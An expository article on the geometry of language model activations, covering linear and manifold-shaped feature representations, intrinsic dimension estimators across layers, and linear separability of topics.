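# Manifolds and subspaces in language model activations

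## Activations, features, subspaces and manifolds

A large language model predicts how a text continues. It represents each word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers who study the geometry of activations try to find out which part of that space a model uses, and what shape the points trace when one thing in the text varies, such as the day of the week, a year or a colour. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks.

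For most of the field's history, researchers have described what models represent in terms of directions. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", was close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The general claim that concepts correspond to directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A newer literature uses the same few basic notions but holds that many concepts occupy loops and other curved shapes.

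### One vector per token

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A table then supplies a starting vector for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map (multiplication by a matrix) and adds its output back. At any depth, the vector equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Within each layer, attention copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, and a small feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector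 into a score for every possible next token.

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, one for each token after each layer. The activation at the token "Wednesday" soon holds more than that word's identity, because attention adds information from the words before it.

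Elhage and colleagues describe two consequences of the additive design. First, the 4,096 coordinate axes are not special. If the whole stream were rotated, and every matrix that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave the same. There is little reason to expect the 1,017th number to mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions and shapes instead. Second, layers can keep information separate by writing it into different subspaces, where it stays until a later layer removes it. A single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions.

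### What it takes for a vector to represent a concept

Researchers use the word "represents" in weaker and stronger senses. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it into three levels. At the lowest level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so the starting vectors of a text represent everything that anyone could work out from the text. The middle level requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or to be in a format that later stages could use. The usual test of format is whether a linear map can extract the information. The highest level requires that the system actually uses the information.

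Interpretability researchers have a standard tool for each of the two upper levels. A probe is a small model, normally linear, that learns to predict a property, such as the day of the week, from activations. Steering tests whether the model uses the property. The researcher changes an activation while the model runs, for instance by adding a vector, and checks whether the output changes to match. Lee and colleagues recount a well-known case in which researchers at Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to talk about the bridge in its answers.

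Probing and steering can give different results, because a probe may succeed on information that doesn't affect the model's output. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often fails to distinguish between information a probe can find and information the model uses. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the property. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99%.

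*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a stricter account, in which an internal state represents a feature if (1) it carries information about the feature, (2) the system can exploit that information, (3) doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and (4) the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. For example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but people don't use that information to navigate. A plot in which the days of the week form a neat circle establishes only the first condition.

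### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis describes an activation h as a sum of a few scaled directions:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ

Each c is a unit vector representing a feature, and each a is a positive number, that feature's strength on this token. The model has very many directions, but only a small number k are active at once. Any two directions are nearly orthogonal, meaning their dot product cᵢ · cⱼ is close to zero. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) gives the example of "Paris", whose activation could be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball.

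Only 4,096 directions can be exactly orthogonal in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If one tolerates small overlaps, however, the possible number grows exponentially with the dimension, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out. A model can then represent more features than it has dimensions, which is what "superposition" means. The price is interference. To read the strength of the first feature, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction:

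c₁ · h = a₁ + a₂(c₁ · c₂) + … + aₖ(c₁ · cₖ)

Everything after a₁ is error. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√4096, or 1/64. With 50 other features active at strength one, the errors partly cancel and leave about √50/64, or 0.11, so the reading is still good. With 10,000 active, the error would be about 1.6, which is larger than the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. In the smallest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues, a network with two dimensions and five features represented only the two most important features when the features were dense. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

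The direction a model adds for a feature can differ from the best direction for reading that feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (how features are added) from linear accessibility (how they can be read). If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a probe for "cat" can still recover the strength of "cat" exactly if the probe's direction is at right angles to "happy".

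Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover feature directions from activations alone. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of non-negative strengths, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies that list by a dictionary D to rebuild the activation. Training minimises ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for using many entries. Each row of D, called an atom, is a candidate feature direction. Anthropic had trained a dictionary with 13 million features by July 2024.

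In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), conceded that the paper's wording had merged two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that two features together give the sum of their vectors and a more intense feature gives a longer vector. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. He argues that most methods would still work if features had several dimensions, but that the field would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add.

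The scope of the hypothesis is just as unsettled. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the circle of days. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since its defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. They propose limiting each claim to one named feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. This makes the claims testable by experiment, but it gives up any general statement about how models represent things.

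### Seven days on a circle

A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a few directions by scaling and adding: a line through the origin from one direction, a plane from two. Take two orthogonal directions u and v, each of length one, in the 4,096-dimensional space of Llama 3 8B. Number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), and suppose that the model places day n at

p(n) = r cos(2πn/7) u + r sin(2πn/7) v

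The seven points are then evenly spaced around a circle of radius r in the plane of u and v. This circle is idealised, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues found arrangements much like it in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, such as a smooth curve or the surface of a ball. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because an angle is enough. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it, which for a circle is two, because a circle does not fit on a line. The ambient dimension, 4,096, is that of the surrounding space and does not depend on the shape. Strictly, seven isolated points, such as those for the days of the week, have dimension zero. Calling them a circle assumes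 that the points between them are also meaningful. Olah suggests testing this by checking whether the model puts "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Embedding dimension depends on how a shape lies in its space. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, illustrate this with rings in brain recordings. A flat ring needs two dimensions and a warped one needs three or more, though a single angle locates every point on either. Neural networks warp shapes easily. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and can fold a straight line so that it needs a plane. Real day circles are warped too, so only an idealised one has an embedding dimension of exactly two. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy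 and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted days and months from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and saw both loops weave through the third, which the earlier flat plots had hidden.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and the share of the variance along each. On the seven ideal points, it would find two directions in the plane of u and v, each with half the variance, and no variance along the remaining 4,094. PCA thus estimates embedding dimension, but it cannot detect that a single angle is enough to specify each point. With noisy data, the estimate also depends on a cutoff, since the analyst counts the directions needed to reach some share of the variance, commonly 80% in neuroscience.

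Instead of lying on a circle, the seven days could each have their own orthogonal direction. Every pair of days would then be the same distance apart, about 1.41r. On the circle, Monday is 0.87r from Tuesday and 1.95r from Thursday, so days closer together in the week are also closer together in space. The circle also takes up only two dimensions instead of seven. A linear probe can identify Wednesday in either case. On the circle, the dot product of each day with the Wednesday point, in units of r², is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest. A successful probe therefore doesn't show whether Wednesday has its own direction or shares a circle with the other days.

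### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Engels and colleagues call a feature truly multi-dimensional, or irreducible, only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. A full circle is irreducible because its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = r², so knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are rotated. Seven separate directions for the days of the week would be reducible, because no two of them are ever active together. Engels and colleagues therefore restate superposition as the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of irreducible features, each in its own small subspace, with the subspaces nearly orthogonal.

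Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, put the shapes themselves into the formula. An activation x is a sum over the small set S of manifolds that are active on the token:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), for i in S

Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold Mᵢ, and the function fᵢ places that point in activation space. Each manifold lies in a flat space of kᵢ dimensions, and its points have the form γ(θ)V + b, where θ holds the intrinsic coordinates, γ gives the shape, the rows of V are orthogonal directions and b is a shift. For the days, θ is the angle, γ(θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ), the rows of V are u and v, b is zero and k is two.

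Now let every manifold be a ray, a half-line from the origin in a fixed direction cᵢ. A point on a ray has one coordinate, its distance aᵢ from the origin, so each term of the sum is aᵢcᵢ and the whole becomes

x = Σ aᵢcᵢ, for i in S

which is the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. The match needs two small repairs. The definition asks for compact manifolds, which are bounded, while a full ray runs to infinity, so one has to cap each strength at some maximum. The definition also leaves out near-orthogonality, which the hypothesis adds. The condition for superposition carries over directly: it arises once the kᵢ add up to more than the number of dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, 4,096 rays would use up the space, and so would 2,048 flat circles.

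A circle of fixed radius can't represent how strongly a day is present. Modell and colleagues therefore write each term as ρ(x)v(x), where ρ(x) is a strength and v(x) is a unit vector that depends on the feature's value. If v is constant, this reduces to the ordinary hypothesis. Olah points out that if intensity means scaling, every point on the manifold extends into a ray. The circle of days, taken at all intensities up to a maximum, then fills a disc, which has intrinsic dimension two. Modell and colleagues remove the extra dimension by rescaling activations to length one before plotting them.

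Bhalla and colleagues adopt their formula as a setting in which they can prove things, without asserting that real networks fit it. In a footnote, they admit that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope". They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, but whether these meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold remains an open problem. For example, the seven noisy clusters of points for the days of the week are compatible with a smooth loop, a seven-sided polygon or seven disconnected pieces.

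### Activation cloud, class subspace and concept manifold

Papers in this field measure three different objects, sometimes under the same name.

The activation cloud is the set of all activations a model produces at one layer over a large and varied body of text. Mackey and colleagues call it the activation manifold. Its dimension is a property of the layer. Under the sum model, the dimensions of its parts add up. At a token with 50 active rays and 10 active circles of fixed radius, the activation can vary in 60 independent ways. A cloud can therefore have dozens of dimensions while every concept in it has one or two.

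A class subspace is fitted to the activations of inputs of a single kind, such as questions about medicine or requests for help with a crime. Researchers look for a low-dimensional flat space that holds most of the variation among these activations, or that separates them from those of other inputs. The result is always flat, even if the activations form a curved shape inside it. Medical questions differ in topic, tone and length, so their subspace mixes many concepts.

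To find a concept manifold, researchers vary one concept and hold the rest as constant as possible. Bhalla and colleagues wrote templates with a slot for a day, an age or a temperature, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, and applied PCA. Averaging the activations for each value, such as each day, helps isolate the concept. If the rest of the sentence varies independently of the day, the centroid of all Wednesday inputs equals the Wednesday point plus an offset shared by every day. The seven centroids then form the original circle, shifted by that offset. Its embedding dimension is still two, because the smallest flat space containing it may be a plane that doesn't pass through the origin. But if the texts mention offices on weekdays and football at weekends, the centroids also reflect that difference, and part of the shape comes from those topics instead of the days.

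Results about one of these objects do not transfer to another. A layer's activations can have a low intrinsic dimension without containing a circle. Even if the days of the week form a perfect circle, it spans only two of 4,096 dimensions and does not show how everything else is arranged.

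## Measuring how many dimensions a layer's activations use

Researchers who measure an activation cloud usually want its intrinsic dimension, which PCA can't provide. The standard methods instead use distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d on a d-dimensional shape. Researchers can therefore estimate the dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius, without knowing the shape.

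### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Let T₁ and T₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and assume that the density of points is constant in this small region. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. A ball of half the radius has (1/2)^d of the volume, so this is the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first. In general, the ratio μ = T₂/T₁ exceeds a value m with probability m^(−d), and the average of log μ is 1/d. The density itself has cancelled out. The TwoNN estimator, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, inverts this average over n points:

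d̂ = n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ)

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.05 and 1.3. Their natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.405, 0.049 and 0.262, which add up to about 0.99. The estimate is 5/0.99, or about 5. Five points are far too few in practice. Changing the ratio of 1.5 to 1.25 would raise the estimate to 6.2. Sampling error is roughly d/√n, which is 45% of the estimate for five points and 1% for 10,000.

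The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, uses more neighbours. It compares the distance to the kth neighbour with the distance to each nearer one. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it as

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ log(T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ]⁻¹, for j = 1 to k−1

With k = 2, this is the TwoNN calculation for a single point. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same inverse but pools all the points. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) omits the inverse from the formula in both the main text and the appendix. The printed formula gives the mean log ratio, which is about 0.05 for a twenty-dimensional shape and falls as the dimension rises. The reported dimensions run from 5 to 37, which makes sense only with the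 inverse, so the error is probably in the text and not in the code.

Very close neighbours can mislead. A slightly noisy circle looks many-dimensional to a method that uses only two neighbours of each point, because at that distance noise hides the curve. A neighbourhood that is too large takes in the bend of the circle, and the estimate goes wrong again. GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the researcher choose the scale by comparing two farther neighbours, usually the kth and the 2kth. If density is constant, the ball that reaches the 40th neighbour holds about twice as many points as the ball that reaches the 20th. The ratio of their radii is then about 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. GRIDE picks the d that makes the observed ratios most probable under the density

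f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k,k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

where B(k,k) does not depend on d. At k = 1 this is the TwoNN distribution. (Here too Joshi and colleagues have a misprint: their log-likelihood contains n₂ − n₁ + 1 where their own density gives n₂ − n₁ − 1.)

All three estimators underestimate the dimension when it is high. Schulte and Rügamer applied TwoNN and the MLE to shapes of known dimension and found that the shortfall grew drastically as the dimension rose. This may be one reason published estimates for language models are mostly between 5 and 40, which is low for a sum of dozens of active features. Features that vary together would also lower the estimates.

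### The rise and fall across layers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured the dimension of activations in transformers trained on proteins and on images. They averaged the activations over all positions in a sequence, so that each protein or image became one point, and applied TwoNN at every layer. In the protein models, the dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers, and rose again near the output. In the image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and fell only to about 22. Information about an image's class or a protein's family was clearest just after the first peak.

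In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a similar peak in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They ran the models on 20-token passages from books, web text and Wikipedia, and recorded the residual stream at the last token, since only that token can attend to the whole passage. They ran GRIDE at several scales and chose one where the estimate was stable. The estimated dimension was in the tens, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it ran from layer 17 to 23.

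Two controls link this peak to what the models had learned. Untrained models had no peak, and when the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension stayed low throughout. Passages that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so by then the model had regrouped them by something other than their initial representation. The performance of probes for syntax and meaning also rose from poor to fair around the peak. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the first full processing of meaning happens during the high-dimensional phase, whereas Valeriani and colleagues had placed it in the valley that follows.

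### Dimension while a model answers a question

Joshi and colleagues asked whether these changes in dimension coincide with the point where a model settles on an answer. They studied 28 open-weight models (their table lists 29), from Pythia 14M to Llama 2 13B. Their multiple-choice questions came from ten datasets of 872 to 7,600 questions each, covering school and university subjects, news topics, grammar, sentiment, and causes and effects. Each prompt ended just before the answer letter, and they kept only the activations at its last token. Their main results used GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours, and the MLE and TwoNN gave similar trends.

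At each layer they took two vectors: the output of the feed-forward network (the MLP output) and the residual stream after the layer had added that output. To find the layer where the answer became readable, they applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream at every layer and checked whether the correct letter scored highest.

The dimension of the MLP output rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. This pattern appeared only where a model's accuracy rose well above chance. The dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly, often only rising or only falling. All the estimates lay between about 5 and 37, in models whose vectors mostly had 768 to 4,096 entries.

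How closely the peak in dimension lines up with the rise in accuracy depends on the task. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the dimension peaked sharply and accuracy jumped as the dimension fell. On the science questions of the MMLU benchmark, Joshi and colleagues report that the steepest gain in accuracy always came after the peak. But they also describe the dimension curve there as flatter and the gain as steady, which fits poorly with the idea that the model reaches its answer abruptly. They judged the timing from plots of the two curves, which show the order of the peak and the gain more clearly than the exact number of layers between them.

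They also conclude that larger models peak earlier and end at a lower dimension, but their final-layer figures for the MLP output give little support to the claim about where models end. GPT-2 XL ends higher than GPT-2 Small on all nine datasets in the tables, and Llama 2 13B ends higher than Llama 2 7B on six of the nine. Instruction tuning has a more consistent effect in Llama 3 8B, where the tuned version ends lower than the original on all nine. On the sentiment dataset SST2, for example, the tuned version ends at 9.7 and the original at 17.4.

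Putting solved examples in the prompt lowered the final-layer dimension across the 28 models. In a separate test on arithmetic, Joshi and colleagues gave Pythia models up to 50 examples. Accuracy generally rose as the dimension fell, especially in the larger models, though the 2.8B model was an exception and some smaller models got worse after a certain number of examples. They interpret the fall in dimension as more efficient compression. A simpler reading is that the examples establish the answer's format, so the activations at the last token vary less.

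A low final dimension doesn't reliably indicate an accurate model. Among the six Llama models, the correlation between final dimension and accuracy was negative on every dataset, but it ranged from −0.02 to −0.72. Among all models that beat chance, it ranged from −0.81 on film reviews to +0.25 on MMLU's social science questions.

### Whether the profiles conflict

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) reports a hump-shaped pattern but calls it a universal "hourglass". The dimension in the six models starts at a moderate value, peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the end. The models were small, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the data were about 1,800 activations per layer from Wikipedia text.

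| Study | Input | Activations | Estimator | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Proteins, images | Average over all positions | TwoNN | Peaks of 20–32 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 20-token passages | Last token, residual stream | GRIDE | In the tens |
| Joshi and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Last token, MLP output and residual stream | Mainly GRIDE | 5–37 over all layers |
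| Mabrok | Wikipedia passages | Every token, residual stream | TwoNN and MLE | Peaks of 19–22 (TwoNN), 23–30 (MLE) |

The choice of estimator affects the measured dimension. On the same activations from GPT-2 XL, Mabrok got a peak of 20.2 with TwoNN and 27.0 with the MLE. A difference of five or ten between two papers is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

The choice of text matters even more. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) first compared passages ending in nouns with passages ending in prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, the nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

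Osman and colleagues explain the reversal by counting neighbours. Suppose N passages end in n different words, with m = N/n passages per word, and activations for the same word cluster together. If k, the rank of the farther neighbour in GRIDE, is smaller than m, both neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate measures how context changes that word's activations. If the nearer neighbour's rank, k/2, is at least m, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate measures how different words are arranged. The switch begins at n = N/k, which is 78 words for 10,000 passages and k = 128. In the first comparison, the average noun had about four passages and the average preposition more than 200, so the noun estimate measured the arrangement of different words, while the preposition estimate measured the effect of context on a single word. They confirmed the predicted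 switch in eight models, and again with the MLE.

This affects the comparison between Cheng and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues. The multiple-choice prompts all end with the same token, after the word "Answer", so every neighbourhood consists of one token in different contexts. The text passages end in many different words, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable, although the shapes of the curves may be. Some early rise is also inevitable in the multiple-choice data, because the vector at the last token is identical for every prompt before the first layer, apart from any information about position, and all later variation must come through attention.

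The central peak seems real. Osman and colleagues found it both within the contexts of single words and across many words, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) reproduced it with TwoNN on 100-word passages. Late peaks are more doubtful. Cheng and colleagues saw a second peak near the output in all five models, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* reports one in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen, but Osman and colleagues could produce a sharp late peak by choosing a number of words near N/k. In late layers the word clusters loosen, and neighbours from other words enter the calculation.

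The remaining difference is that Cheng and colleagues found a clear hump in the residual stream, while Joshi and colleagues mostly found a smooth trend. Using a single last token can't explain this difference, because the hump still appeared when Osman and colleagues used only one noun. Narrow tasks, a shared template and smaller samples are all possible causes. Running both kinds of prompt through the same model with the same estimator would help separate these causes.

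### From a peak to a decision

Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as "correlational rather than causal", and other results support that caution. The hump isn't specific to answering questions. In Mabrok's data, GPT-2 Small has one on Wikipedia text, yet it scored 21% on the MMLU science questions, where guessing gives 25%. On arithmetic, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the dimension of the residual stream had reached a low point, not a peak. Together, these results suggest that neither a peak nor a low point reliably marks a decision.

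The measure of when the answer appears is also biased, because it uses the final matrix, which training has fitted to the last layer. An earlier layer may already encode the answer in a form that a probe trained on that layer could decode but the final matrix can't. The decision may therefore occur earlier than the curves indicate, perhaps before the peak.

The assumption of constant density is also least reliable once a model has chosen between A and B, which is the stage of interest. Its activations may then form two dense groups with few points between them. If each group holds more than 40 prompts, GRIDE compares neighbours within a group and largely ignores the distance between the groups, so it measures the variation that remains among prompts with the same answer. The final-layer estimates range from about 9 to 30, far more than a choice among two or four letters requires, so the fall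 in dimension isn't a collapse onto the answer.

The strongest evidence for a link is that the hump was missing where models performed near chance. But models that can do a task differ in many ways from those that can't, and a better-organised middle layer could produce both the hump and the right answer. Researchers could test the link more directly by preventing the activations from contracting after the peak. If the answer then appeared later or not at all, contraction would be part of the mechanism.

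### Whether the whole cloud is a manifold

An estimator returns a number for any set of points, whether or not they lie on a manifold. Schulte and Rügamer argue that for neural networks this number does not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. Their proof relies on most layers being Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can bend a line or flatten a surface, but it can't turn a line into a filled square. The true dimension therefore can't rise from one of these layers to the next, so the rise in estimated dimension in the first half of each hump must have another cause.

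The proof is weaker evidence against the language-model results than the paper suggests. It applies to the map from one whole layer to the next, which takes the vectors of all the tokens as input. Cheng et al. and Joshi et al. measure only the last token's vectors, to which attention keeps adding information from the other tokens. The dimension of those vectors can therefore rise while the dimension of the whole layer stays the same or falls.

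Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given length and finitely many activations at each layer. A finite set of points has dimension zero. The estimators describe a smooth shape that might pass near the points, as it appears at a chosen scale. Schulte and Rügamer propose a different explanation for the hump. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimated dimension rose and fell almost in step with an entropy measure of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. On this view, the middle layers spread their variance over more directions, and the dimension of any manifold may stay the same.

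There is direct evidence that the vectors entering a model's first layer do not lie on a manifold. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), Robinson and colleagues tested these vectors token by token in several models. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at dozens of tokens, including "Georgia" and "Vladimir", with p-values below 0.0005. The vectors also failed to fit a fibre bundle, a looser kind of smooth structure. In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026), Konior, Quemy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the space as a whole is not smooth, which still allows for regular structure in small neighbourhoods.

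These tests cover token vectors before the model adds any context. Mabrok proposes that later layers organise the activations into a smooth, connected manifold, and cites their low dimension and small local curvature as support. Neither is strong evidence, because the dimension estimates already assume local smoothness, and any small group of points lies close to some flat space if that space has enough dimensions.

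The neighbour counts of Osman and colleagues suggest that activations form separate word clusters rather than a single sheet, though a finite sample can't show whether thin regions connect the clusters. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours shared its last word. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, still far above chance.

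Joshi and colleagues assume a single manifold and leave methods that allow several to future work. If the data lay on several manifolds with different dimensions, their estimate might not match the dimension of any of them. For example, if half the points lay on a five-dimensional piece and half on a twenty-dimensional one, the average log ratio would be (1/5 + 1/20)/2 = 0.125, so TwoNN would give a dimension of 8. Averaging the local estimates directly would give 12.5.

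## Topics and harmful requests as separable linear subspaces

If the activations at a layer form many groups instead of one smooth sheet, it might be enough to describe them as regions divided by flat boundaries, with one region for each kind of text. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) make this claim about six scientific topics in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They studied the activations of 11 models that predict text from left to right. They report that high-level meaning consistently lies in low-dimensional subspaces, and that different topics are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. The separation was clearer in deeper layers. It was also clearer when prompts asked for structured reasoning or elicited behaviour linked to safety training, even if the surface content stayed the same.

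The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. The title of the December conference version moves the emphasis from subspaces to separability, but the two properties overlap. A linear classifier for six topics computes a score for each topic from a dot product with the activation and picks the highest. Only the differences between scores matter, so if the classifier can separate the six topics, it can do so in a subspace of at most five dimensions, and two topics need only one.

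A subspace's low dimension is informative only if the method used to find the subspace ignores the topic labels, as PCA does. Dimension here means the dimension of a flat space, not the intrinsic dimension. The abstract doesn't state the dimension of the subspaces or the method used to determine it.

### What a separating plane shows

Two sets of activations are linearly separable if some direction w and number b make w · x + b positive for every x in the first set and negative for every x in the second. A cluster inside a ring is not linearly separable from the ring, because any line with the cluster on one side also has part of the ring on that side. Two curved shapes that lie side by side can be separable. Separability therefore shows that the classes don't surround or interleave with each other, but it doesn't show what shape they have.

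In a space with thousands of dimensions, even meaningless classes often pass. Thomas Cover worked out how often in 1965. Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways to divide them into two classes with a plane through the origin. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Every existing division survives when a new point arrives. If the plane can pass exactly through the new point, a small nudge puts the point on either side, so that division counts twice. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(p, N−1) such divisions. Hence

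C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and repeating the step gives

C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p−1 choose i), for i = 0 to N−1

For four points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible divisions. The fraction is exactly one half whenever there are twice as many points as dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a hyperplane can therefore separate 8,192 randomly labelled points half the time. The success rate drops sharply around that number, from about 98% for 8,000 points to about 1% for 8,400, according to Orhan's approximation. With 4,096 points or fewer, every labelling can be separated. A researcher who collected 500 texts on each of six topics could shuffle all the topic labels and still separate the 3,000 activations perfectly, provided they were in general position.

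Real activations often lie close to a smaller subspace, and separability then depends on the dimension of that subspace. In ten dimensions, 20 randomly labelled points have about a 50% chance of being linearly separable, and 1,000 are almost never separable. If Saglam and colleagues found their subspaces without using the labels, perfect separation of a large sample inside them would be strong evidence of real structure. If they searched the full space for a boundary, perfect separation would be weak evidence unless the boundary also worked on new texts.

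Accuracy on held-out data can distinguish a real separation between topics from a plane fitted to random labels, even when the sample is small. A plane fitted to random labels classifies new points correctly only half the time on average. On 200 new texts split equally between two topics, guessing would reach 60% accuracy only about 0.3% of the time.

Cover's count treats each text as a separate point. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applies an extension of the count to whole classes, where all the examples of a class must fall on the same side of a plane. Manifold capacity is the number of classes per dimension at which a plane can make half of all random divisions of the classes into two groups. If every class shrinks to a point, the capacity is 2, as in Cover's result. The study used 50 examples per class, so the capacity with no class structure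 is 2/50, or 0.04. Untrained language models have capacities close to this lower bound.

The study also found that deeper layers do not always separate classes better. In BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, the capacity for parts of speech and several other categories rose with depth when the word was hidden and fell when it was visible. A visible word's activations start out well separated from those of other words, then spread out as the model adds context. For a hidden word, the model has to build up the information from the surrounding words.

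### Vocabulary and the wording of prompts

A probe can score well on held-out texts by memorising words, because most of the words in those texts also appear in its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much this can help in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained probes to predict the tags from activations of the language model ELMo. A probe can do this only by memorising words. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.8% accuracy on the random tags and 97.3% on real parts of speech. A linear probe reached 71.2% on the random tags and 97.2% on parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26 for the linear probe.

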